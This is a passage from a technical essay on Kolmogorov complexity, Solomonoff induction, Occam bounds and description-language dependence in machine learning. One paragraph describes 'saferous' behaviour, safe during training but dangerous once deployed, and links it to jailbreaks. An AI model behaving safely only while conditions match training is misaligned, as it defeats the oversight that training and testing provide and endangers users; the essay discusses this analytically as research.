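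The theorem's cross-entropy includes the examples a classifier learned from, so the theorem limits how well a small classifier can fit random labels. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, it does not directly concern off-training-set error. It also applies to nearly every random dataset individually, whereas Wolpert's result is an average. In Wolpert's setting, some lucky rule is entirely right on any given dataset, but here a rule that gets all the random labels right is about as long as the labels.

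### Labels that compress

We can also use the inequality in the proof to bound the complexity of real labels from a classifier's performance. If a short classifier predicts the labels of a real dataset well, the total length of the classifier and the coded labels is an upper bound on K(Y|X), which we can compare with the n log₂ C bits that a plain list of labels would take.

Goldblum and colleagues made this comparison with small neural networks. Storing all of a network's parameters would use up the savings, so they trained each network within a random subspace, where the parameters could move only along a limited number of fixed random directions. A short program can regenerate the directions, so only the distances moved along them need storing. They used 250 to 2,000 directions for tabular data and 2,000 to 5,000 for images. In the last 20 passes through the data, training also rounded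 the distances to a few possible values. The total size is the sum of the coded labels, the coded parameters, and a Python program of about 2.5 kilobytes that contains the network's design and the decoder.

The tables came from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. The labels of most tables compressed to well below the size of a plain list, as did the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so its labels take about 166,000 bits as a plain list, as in the example above. The program alone takes about 20,000 bits. A table with two classes, at one bit per label, would therefore need more than 20,000 rows before any compression was possible, so a small table can fail this test however simple its labels are.

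An older experiment gives a clearer idea of how far labels can shrink. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) describes a *prequential* code, in which nobody has to transmit the network's parameters at all. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs and start with the same untrained network. The sender codes a first batch of labels with the network's initial probabilities, which are little better than guesses. Both sides then train the network on that batch and use it to code the next one, and so on. In the notation of *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the total cost is

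L = Σ −log pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th.

The labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compressed to 4,100 bits, about 2.1 per cent of the length of a plain list. This is 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for a guess among ten digits. The 4,100 bits do not include the program for the network and its training. If that program took another 20,000 bits, the total would still be about an eighth of the length of the plain list.

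This kind of code is the best evidence I have found for the link between compression and learning, because the network has to predict each batch of labels before it trains on that batch.

 A network that merely memorised old labels would save nothing on the new ones.

The 2018 paper also suggested that a prequential code in some sense contains the description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the labels and the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this by showing that the code's regret, roughly the extra bits used to send labels before the network had finished learning, is an upper bound on the description length of the network's parameters. But this length is relative to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce, so a low value does not by itself mean that the network has a short description on a universal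 Turing machine.

### Why nature might be simple

Physics offers one explanation for these results. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that the functions of practical interest often need exponentially fewer parameters than functions in general. They attribute this to properties common in physics, such as symmetry, locality and polynomial log-probabilities.

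Such properties can greatly reduce the number of parameters needed to describe a probability distribution. An arbitrary distribution over the settings of 1,000 on-off switches in a row has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 free parameters. If the logarithm of the probability is a polynomial of degree two, about 500,000 are enough. If, in addition, only neighbouring switches affect each other (locality), about 2,000 are enough. If the same rule also applies everywhere along the row (symmetry), two are enough.

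Lin and colleagues add compositionality, which means that complicated things are built from simpler parts in stages. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers, or over a million neurons for twenty numbers, while a deeper network can multiply them two at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, also identifies locality and compositionality as the two main kinds of structure that deep networks exploit.

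It doesn't follow that every question about a physical system is simple. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) treats it as an open problem whether this layered kind of locality follows from the basic equations of physics. It claims only that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. Locality is also different from low Kolmogorov complexity. Whether a bucket holds an odd number of sand grains depends on every grain, so the question is not local, yet a very short program answers it. The argument from physics supports a preference for particular kinds of short program, which is more specific than a preference for short programs in general and does not justify that broader preference.

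Biology provides another explanation. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, apply algorithmic information theory to the forms that evolution produces. In their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, they restate their claim that new variation is strongly biased towards phenotypes (organisms' physical traits) with simple descriptions. This bias operates before natural selection, which can only act on variants that have arisen.

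The mechanism is like monkeys at typewriters, except that the monkeys type programs. They have a 2⁻³⁰ chance of typing a particular 30-bit program, even if its output is thousands of bits long, but only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular thousand-bit output directly. If genes work somewhat like programs for building bodies, random mutations will produce forms with short programs far more often than forms that need long ones. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* gives the example of protein complexes, which are clusters of proteins that bind together. Symmetrical clusters are common, and the bonding patterns that produce them take less information to describe. The same bias appears in "biomorphs", computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simplified model of how bodies develop. The paper acknowledges that clear evidence from the development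 of real organisms will be harder to obtain than evidence from molecules.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this idea to learning. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for responding to its surroundings. A wrong response is fatal. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. If molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complex ones, simple rules are more common at the start, and the survivors do better than chance whenever the right response follows a simple rule.

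Evolution also accumulates detail that no short program generates. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* describes it as the foremost domain of broken symmetry, or of "frozen accidents", chance events whose results later generations inherit. Each accident lengthens a full description, so a protein complex can have a simple shape even though the genome that encodes it is not simple. Protein shapes are also very different from the data used to predict flight delays. These arguments make it less surprising that real data have structure, but showing that they do requires examining the data.

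### How much the measurements establish

Very little structure is enough to rule out the uniform prior. A million labels of which exactly one per cent are 1s, in random places, can be described in about 81,000 bits, a compression of more than 90 per cent. The chance of drawing labels this compressible from a uniform prior is negligible. Yet only the overall frequency of 1s can be learned, and no method can work out where the unseen 1s are.

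Goldblum and colleagues guarded against this in their tables by cutting every class down to the size of the smallest. With equal classes, a network can save bits only by predicting labels from inputs. Their label experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection of uniform randomness, although they present some of the results that way. But they trained a separate network on each dataset. The experiments show that many labellings are simple, but we would need a separate argument to show that they are simple in the same way, as a single general learner would require.

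Their figures for unlabelled data are less impressive. They used bzip2, a general-purpose compressor, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and the LibriSpeech collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. After random shuffling, which destroys the order of the data but keeps the frequency of each symbol, the compressed sizes were 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. The original order therefore made the compressed text 53 per cent smaller, but the compressed speech only 14 per cent smaller. These sizes are only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, and a compressor designed for sound would do better. But no program can do much to shorten the background noise in recordings or the random variation that a camera's sensor adds to photographs. The claim that real data are simple is therefore an exaggeration when applied to whole datasets.

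The claim is more plausible for labels given inputs than for the inputs themselves. A photograph of a dog may need a megabyte, most of it for fur and grass, while the rule that connects photographs to the word "dog" is the same for all of them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes the random information in data from the structural information. Plain colour gradients and repetitive code have little of either. Pictures of animals have a lot of structure, but if their pixels are shuffled, the randomness remains high and there is almost nothing left to learn. A learner also gets almost nothing from a string of a million 1s, which is about as simple as a string can be. The most useful data therefore lie somewhere between the simplest and the most complex, and K alone doesn't identify them.

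Finzi and colleagues use the term *epiplexity* for the structural part that a learner with limited computing power can find. A rough way to measure it is to train a network and add up the amount by which its loss on each label exceeds its final loss. If the loss is 2 bits on each of the first 1,000 labels and 0.5 bits on each later one, the excess is 1,500 bits, an estimate of how much the network has absorbed. The remaining 0.5 bits per label count as noise. Finzi and colleagues report that such estimates track performance on later tasks and help explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They add that a high value does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. Their measure depends on the learner's computing power because some strings with very short programs look random to every feasible learner. *Learning,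 Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) argues that classical Kolmogorov complexity is by itself an inadequate foundation for computational learning, because it is uncomputable and some of its useful properties can fail once programs have a time limit.

Structure in the inputs cannot replace structure in the labels. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) criticizes the textbook no-free-lunch theorem for assuming uniformly distributed inputs, which real data rarely have, and proves a version for uneven distributions. In this version, the number of examples that suffices for learning grows roughly as the exponential of the inputs' Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely they spread. If only a few thousand inputs occur in practice, a learner can see most of them and doesn't need to generalize to the rest. But if the labels are arbitrary and the inputs are varied, concentrating the inputs somewhat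 only reduces the number of examples needed.

A more serious difficulty is that datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems. People collect data when they expect the inputs to be informative about the labels. A table of flight delays, for example, includes the airline and departure time because people expect them to help predict delays. In CIFAR-10, people assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, so a workable procedure for getting from picture to label was certain to exist. A dataset on which every method fails is also less likely to become a benchmark. Public collections would therefore be full of compressible datasets even if most questions about the world had incompressible answers.

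Goldblum and colleagues respond to the worst-case theorem by arguing that it doesn't matter if learners fail on problems nobody wants to solve. That is fair, but people also want to solve problems that may be unsolvable, such as predicting the date of the next large earthquake or next year's share prices. Published datasets underrepresent such problems. How much this matters depends on what we include in meaning (d), the range of problems our world poses. If we include only tasks that people already perform or have good reason to think feasible, the selection does no harm, because a general learner would face the same selection. If we also include open questions in science, existing benchmarks are a biased sample. A better sample would start from a list of prediction problems that people drew up before anyone had tried to solve them, and would count the failures.

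## What a simplicity prior guarantees

Even if most problems people care about have short descriptions, a learner has to use this fact without knowing which description is right. Solomonoff induction does so with a very strong guarantee, but only for predicting sequences, where the predictor receives the right answer after every guess. Less can be proved about a learner that gets a fixed set of training examples, and even less about search.

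### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor reads a string of bits and gives a probability to each possible next bit. It relies on a universal Turing machine that prints its output one bit at a time and never erases anything. The procedure is to

1. take every program for this machine, including those that never stop;
2. give a program of length L the weight 2⁻ᴸ, counting only the bits of the program that the machine has read;
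3. delete every program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far;
4. let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, each with its own weight.

In a simplified case, the bits so far are 01010101 and only three programs fit them. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever. A 13-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s, and a 15-bit program also prints a 1 next. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 32/37, or about 86 per cent, that the next bit is 0. If it is 0, the predictor discards the two longer programs.

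M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs stop printing after x, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them so that they add up to 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that these weights can come from treating all programs alike. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data, and all programs of that length are equally likely. If the machine never reads past the tenth bit of a program, the other 90 bits can be anything, so 2⁹⁰ of the 100-bit programs behave the same way. If it reads 13 bits, only 2⁸⁷ do, an eighth as many. A uniform prior over programs therefore produces a simplicity prior over outputs, which they regard as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. But a uniform prior over outputs leads to the no-free-lunch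 theorems, and the derivation doesn't justify making the prior uniform over programs instead.

Each program makes definite predictions, but the vote can still express uncertainty. If the bits are coin tosses, most of the surviving programs consist of a short instruction to copy the rest of the program to the output, followed by a record of the tosses. The next bit of the record can be 0 or 1 with equal weight, so the vote splits evenly. Mixing probabilistic predictors instead of programs, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description, gives the same predictor up to a constant factor.

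No computer can carry out this procedure. The lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, as do some of the constants in the guarantees below, but the guarantees hold for any such machine.

### The cost of competing with a rival

The usual score for probabilistic predictions is the *log loss*, the sum of −log *p* over the outcomes that occurred, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to each one. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each loses one bit per symbol. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so the log loss on a sequence *x* is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to *x* as a whole. A predictor's *regret* is how much more it loses than a rival on the same data.

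Ebtekar and colleagues derive the main guarantee in a single line. Take any list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ gives the sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of them, wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of ξ − loss of νᵢ ≤ log(1/wᵢ)

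The right-hand side does not depend on the data or the length of the sequence, even if an opponent who knows the mixture chooses every symbol.

In Solomonoff's mixture, a rival predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the mixture's regret against it is at most 1,000 bits. Over a million binary symbols, this is 0.001 bits per symbol. Over 100 symbols it is 10 bits per symbol, which is too loose to be useful because blind guessing loses only one bit per symbol. If the rival beats guessing by 0.01 bits per symbol, the mixture's total loss is guaranteed to be no higher than that of guessing after 100,000 symbols. If the rival's program is a megabyte long, the regret bound is about 8 million bits, so over a million symbols the mixture may do no better than guessing even if the rival predicts perfectly.

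Solomonoff's predictor is therefore general in sense (c). It predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate. A short program can still estimate that chance from the tosses so far, and Solomonoff's predictor does almost as well as this program.

The derivation gives a bound of the same form for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs. But no choice of weights can make the bound small for every rival. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,000 rivals can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above, and an infinite list of rivals must include some with weights arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior therefore determines which rivals have a small bound, and Solomonoff's prior favours those with short programs.

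The regret can be much smaller than the length of a rival's program. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper bound, in which the regret is at most a constant plus the amount of information the rival's code contains about the data. This information is the number of bits by which access to the code would shorten a description of the data. In their example, a randomised algorithm with an endless supply of random bits has an infinitely long description, but the regret is small if neither the algorithm nor the bits are related to the data. To win by a million bits, a rival needs code containing about a million bits of information about the data. It could have stored some of the answers or learned a great deal from similar data.

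### Data from a computable source

If a 1,000-bit program generates the whole sequence without randomness, it predicts every symbol with no loss, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits in total. The predictor loses more than one bit whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability below 1/2, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times, even in an infinite sequence. Each such mistake removes more than half of the weight remaining across all programs, and the total never falls below the true program's 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

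Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates a theorem from 1978 that extends this to sources with randomness. Let μ be a computable source, which gives each bit a probability that may depend on all the earlier bits. At each step, take the difference between the probability of a 1 according to the predictor and according to μ, and square it. The expected sum of these squares, over the entire sequence, is below approximately

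½ K(μ) ln 2

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. The mixture bound explains this figure. The expected regret against μ is at most about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units, and at each step the squared difference is at most half of the expected regret.

For a source of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347. A prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so on average there are at most about 34,700 of these. In a sequence of 100 million symbols, that is at most about one prediction in 2,900.

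Most of the errors can come late. Solomonoff imagines asking a system many questions about algebra until it makes few errors, then suddenly switching to linguistics, where nobody would expect the low error rate to continue. The theorem allows for this because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that knows only algebra. If the longer description takes 5,000 bits instead of 1,000, the bound rises from 347 to about 1,730, and most of that error may come after the switch. The guarantee covers every computable subject, but it does not ensure that learning one subject helps with the next.

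Rathmanner and Hutter make this more precise with a bound on future errors. After n symbols, the bound is proportional to K(μ|x) + K(n), apart from a constant, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ given the data x seen so far. Their example is a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. Before any data arrive, the bound allows an error of about that size. Once the predictor has seen the picture, a short instruction to repeat it describes everything that follows, so few further errors are possible. If the future is nothing like the past, K(μ|x) is about as large as K(μ), and the data have helped little. The theorem holds without assuming that the future will resemble the past, an assumption Hume thought induction needed, but the bound is weak when the future differs.

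Preferring short programs also has odd effects on single predictions. After n 1s in a row, the predictor assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a 0 coming next, because the program "print n 1s, then a 0" has to specify n. One million is easier to specify than 982,093, so the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

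### Learning from a fixed training set

The bounds for sequences do not hold for a fixed training set, so Lattimore and Hutter looked for direct guarantees on off-training-set error.

They first assume that the target function is drawn from Solomonoff's prior. There are two labels, the inputs are all strings of n bits, and the learner has seen the labels of all but k of them. They prove that for any fixed k and large enough n, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2.

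The proof uses a simple learner that predicts 1 for the remaining inputs if every label it has been given is a 1. Otherwise it makes a constant prediction, chosen to keep its average error at or below 1/2. Its advantage comes entirely from the function that labels everything 1. This function keeps at least a fixed weight as n grows, while the weights of the functions that have a 0 only among the last k inputs shrink towards zero. If the constant function had a weight of 1/1,000, the proof would guarantee an expected error of about 49.95 per cent. With n = 20 and k = 3, the learner would be given 1,048,573 labels to get this advantage on the remaining three. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", and they doubt that even the best learner would do well under this prior without good training data.

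A preference for simplicity can mislead a learner even when the target function is about as simple as a function can be. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first bit. A learner trained on only the first eight inputs gets eight 0s as labels. (The paper has "sixteen" here, but its training set has eight inputs.) The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If a coin toss decides whether each input is in the training set, the chance that the last eight are all left out is only 1 in 256. Sixteen labels are too few for Kolmogorov complexity to mean much, since the choice of machine matters more than the data, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear with more than 1,000 inputs.

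Their main theorem concerns a learner that considers all ways of labelling the inputs and chooses the one with the lowest complexity, given the inputs, that agrees with the training examples. Someone selects the training inputs at random. If the learner sees a share θ of the n inputs, its off-training-set error is below

(2K(Y|X) + K(X) + c) / (n(1 − θ) log₂(1/(1 − θ)))

Here K(Y|X) is the complexity of the true labels given the inputs, K(X) is the complexity of the inputs, and c is a sum of constants. (The paper uses a close relative of K based on M.)

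The proof shows that if a learner made many errors, the random selection of training inputs could be compressed. If the learner sees a share θ = 10 per cent of about a million inputs, recording which ones it saw takes about 492,000 bits, and a random selection has no description much shorter than that. But the description can be shortened by including both the true labels and the labels the learner chose. The learner's labels agree with every training example, so it cannot have seen any input where the two differ. Each error therefore shortens the description of the selection by at least log₂(1/(1 − θ)) bits. Describing the true labels takes K(Y|X) bits. Describing the learner's labels takes no more, because the learner chose the simplest labelling that fits the training examples, and the true labelling also fits. If the errors removed more bits than the two sets of labels added, the selection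 would have a short description, which is impossible for a random one.

Suppose the inputs are all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and a random 10 per cent of them are training examples. Suppose also that the true labels need a program of 1,000 bits, and that the list of inputs, which is easy to generate, needs 100. Lattimore and Hutter expect each constant to be around 100 to 500 bits. With 500 for each of the two constants in c, the numerator is 3,100 bits. Each error saves at least 0.152 bits, so the learner makes at most about 20,400 errors on the 943,718 unseen inputs, or 2.2 per cent. Without the constants and the 100 bits for the inputs, the bound would be 1.4 per cent.

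This calculation uses the actual share of inputs seen. The theorem as published also requires the number of training examples to stay within a fixed distance of θn for every n. Coin tosses don't satisfy this, because the typical distance from θn grows with the square root of n. For a fixed n, however, the proof needs only the actual share.

If the inputs were photographs, K(X) would be very large. A second version of the theorem uses a different constant and replaces K(X) with 2(log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n), which is about 49 bits for a million inputs. Under this version, the labels can be easy to learn even if the inputs are very noisy.

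The theorem's bound holds for each target function separately, assumes no prior over targets, and excludes inputs the learner has already seen. It is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because for nearly all targets K(Y|X) is so large that the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The bound is also useless for many sets of labels that are clearly not random, including those that compress to half their length. In the numerical case, it falls below 50 per cent only if the labels have a description of less than about 35,300 bits, or 3.4 per cent of the number of labels.

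The random selection matters as much as the short description. The training inputs must be a random sample of the collection the learner will face later. A learner trained on past cases and used on future ones has no such sample, and may be in the same position as the learner that saw only the first eight strings.

### Choosing among many candidates

Lattimore and Hutter assume that the labels contain no noise. Goldblum and colleagues use a more common guarantee, often called an Occam bound, which allows for noise. It applies to examples drawn independently from one source. Before seeing them, one gives each candidate rule h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

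R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where R̂(h) is the rule's share of errors on the n examples and R(h) is its probability of error on a fresh one.

The derivation starts with a single rule h. The probability that its share of errors on n examples falls short of its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). One can choose ε separately for each rule so that e^(−2nε²) equals δP(h). The probabilities for all the rules then add up to at most δ, and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. Rules with larger weights get narrower margins.

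With Solomonoff-style weights, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the length of the rule's program in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, 100,000 examples and a δ of 1 per cent, the margin is about six percentage points. The margin doesn't depend on how many other programs there are or how the learner chose this one.

Goldblum and colleagues use the bound to argue that a machine can take over the choice of model from a human expert. They imagine one that chooses among 100 million trained models by cross-validation, with 20,000 held-back examples. One might expect it to find a model that fits those examples by luck. With equal weights, P(h) is 10⁻⁸, and for a δ of 1 per cent the formula gives

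√((18.4 + 4.6) / 40,000) = 0.024

so each model's true error exceeds its validation error by at most 2.4 percentage points. The paper states a looser figure of 3.4, which is the result of dividing by n instead of 2n. Either way, the cost of choosing among so many models is small, because it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

The calculation shows that automatic selection need not overfit, but it does not show that any of the 100 million models is good. If the labels were coin tosses, the model with the lowest validation error would have a validation error of about 48 per cent and a true error of 50 per cent. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, in general, theory can rule out either overfitting (doing much worse on fresh data than on the examples) or underfitting (doing badly on the examples themselves), but not both. The Occam bound limits overfitting, but whether any rule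 has both a large prior weight and a low error depends on the world.

Goldblum and colleagues go further and consider all the models that fit into a short piece of code. They cite a near state-of-the-art image classifier that is only 280 characters long in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough to choose among all programs of that length. This is optimistic, because 280 characters are 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, and with 50,000 examples the bound still allows a gap of about 12 percentage points. Reducing the gap to three points would take more than 800,000 examples. The program is also this short only because it relies heavily on library code that the 280 characters don't include.

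The Occam bound, like the mixture bound, holds for any weights fixed in advance. The same formula would apply to a prior that gave a large weight to the cubic rule from the small problem about 0 and a tiny one to "repeat the input". The guarantee is useful only if the prior happens to give large weight to rules that are accurate in our world.

### Search under a simplicity prior

A simplicity prior helps much less with search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) examines how much a good search method can gain when the probability of a function f, given its sets of possible inputs and values, is proportional to 2^(−K(f)).

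They first prove that search methods are no longer all equal. A needle-in-a-haystack function has the value 1 at exactly one input and 0 at all the others. If the needle is at the first input, a short program of fixed length describes the function. With a million inputs, most positions take about 20 bits to specify, so at least one of these functions is much less probable than the first. Since the two are shuffled versions of each other, this violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for all methods to perform equally. For a large enough set of inputs, some methods also do better on the measure that usually matters, the expected number of evaluations before a method finds the maximum.

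But this advantage is limited. For any computable search method, a program can simulate the method on every possible function and print one on which the method finds the maximum last. This program is only slightly longer than the method itself, and its length does not depend on the number of inputs. The function it prints is therefore fairly simple, and the prior gives it at least a fixed weight. The method must evaluate every input to find that function's maximum, so its expected number of evaluations is at least a constant times the number of inputs.

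Everitt and colleagues calculate that the constant is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search method with a 100-bit description. With a trillion inputs, the bound then requires far less than one evaluation, so it has no practical effect.

Their other bound is more troublesome, because it covers every method, including those that no computer could run. Needle functions are all simple, since each can be described by a fixed instruction and the needle's position. The prior therefore gives at least a fixed share of its weight to a problem in which the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. On that problem, any method needs on average about half as many evaluations as there are inputs, by Igel and Toussaint's formula. If the problem's share of the weight were 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, any method would need at least 477,000 evaluations on average to search a trillion inputs. The bound is a tiny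 fraction of the total, but it doubles when the number of inputs doubles.

A learner that always predicts 0 is wrong about a needle function on only one input, but a search method has to find that input. Unlike a predictor, it also has to divide its evaluations between learning about the function and testing the inputs that look best so far. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the constants in their results are likely to be very small in practice. But they conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure how hard a function is to search, and they leave open what would.

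## Whether simplicity depends on the description language

A prior that favours straight lines suits data that lie on a straight line. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs. Since a short program can print a straight line, a repeated picture or the digits of π, this prior seems to favour no particular kind of structure. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with the standard axioms of set theory, within which all of mathematics can be formulated. They think Solomonoff's prior can likewise deal with any inductive problem.

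A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the choice of language determines which rules count as simple, then a prior that favors short programs has a particular bias, which comes from whoever chooses the language.

### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, there is an interpreter for V on U, a fixed string of bits that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. If the shortest program for x on V has 5,000 bits and the interpreter has 300, then U can print x from 5,300 bits. In general,

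K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant.

This result is strong for long data. If each interpreter is 300 bits long, the two complexities of a ten-million-bit string differ by at most 0.00003 bits per symbol. The bounds on Solomonoff's predictor also change only by a constant.

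However, the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. He then defines a new machine that prints s if a program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would if it starts with 1. The new machine is universal and adds at most one bit to the complexity of any other string. But the complexity of s drops from about a million bits to one, and its prior probability rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than 1/2. The theorem still holds because the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the new one.

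Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two universal machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol that they assign to it converge. But if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose two machines that assign it complexities that differ by any amount. Every actual dataset is a finite sequence, so some universal machine gives it a one-bit description. For any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

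Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be described as a simplicity prior, because some code gives each item of probability *p* a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, rounded up. An item with a probability of 1/8 gets three bits. Under the uniform prior, every labelling of 1,000 inputs gets 1,000 bits, so all of them are equally simple. Saying that a learner prefers simple rules is therefore uninformative unless one specifies the code.

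### Grue and the cubic rule

Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they conflict about emeralds first examined after that date.

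The date in the definition of "grue" makes it more complicated than "green" only in a language that takes "green" and "blue" as basic words. If the basic words are instead "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, then the definition of "green" needs a date.

The small problem about 0 has the same form. "Repeat the input" and the cubic rule both fit the three examples, and counting rules doesn't separate them. Now describe the label y of each input x by a different number (again modulo 19),

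z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At the three examples the product is 0, so z equals y and the data look the same in both descriptions. But the cubic rule becomes z = x, and "repeat the input" becomes z = x − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Someone who thought in terms of z would find the cubic rule obvious and "repeat the input" contrived.

In ordinary arithmetic, a description of the cubic rule has to include the numbers 4, 8 and 11. There are 969 ways to choose three of the nineteen numbers, so specifying them takes about ten bits. A simplicity prior therefore gives the cubic rule roughly a thousandth of the weight of "repeat the input". In the language of z, it gives the cubic rule roughly a thousand times the weight of "repeat the input".

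Ebtekar and colleagues think the two rules differ in more than vocabulary. We can easily write a program that settles on "repeat the input" after the first example. Before seeing all three examples, we could not have written one that settles on this particular cubic rule, because the program would have to contain information equivalent to them. This is true for people working with ordinary arithmetic. A person whose language already included z would have the three numbers in advance.

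They also give a version of grue for AI safety. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but fails once the system is in use, every safe response in training is also saferous, so the examples do not determine which of the two the system will learn. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, introduce a condition of this kind.

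### Universal intelligence on a bad machine

A bad choice of machine adds a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can permanently harm an agent's performance, because an agent's actions affect what it gets to observe.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is a process that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the score of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) as

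Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(ν, π)

The sum runs over a class of environments ν that includes every computable one. V(ν, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in ν, with later rewards given less weight and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, chooses its actions to maximise this sum, so it has the highest possible score by definition.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An interpreter can easily be longer than 100 bits, so a change of machine can change the complexity ranking of the environments the score depends on most.

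Leike and Hutter show how bad the dependence on the description language can get. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again after the first deviation. They then form a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every environment still has some weight, so the new prior is also universal.

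An agent that maximises expected reward under this prior obeys the policy as long as it expects a reward above ε from obeying. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent assigns the threat a probability of about 99 per cent. It therefore expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from disobeying, which is less than it expects from obeying. Its belief in the threat never weakens, because the environments with and without the threat produce the same observations until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic* prior.

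They derive three results about Legg and Hutter's measure:

- Some versions of AIXI, each optimal by the standard of its own machine, score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores close to 0 while other policies score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which its score is close to the maximum.

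A dogmatic prior can make an agent fail even at a simple prediction game. Suppose the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but the prior makes it expect to lose later rewards if it departs from a policy that is right on only every third bit. The agent sticks to that policy and does worse than random guessing. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because the expected loss of later rewards doesn't affect its choice.

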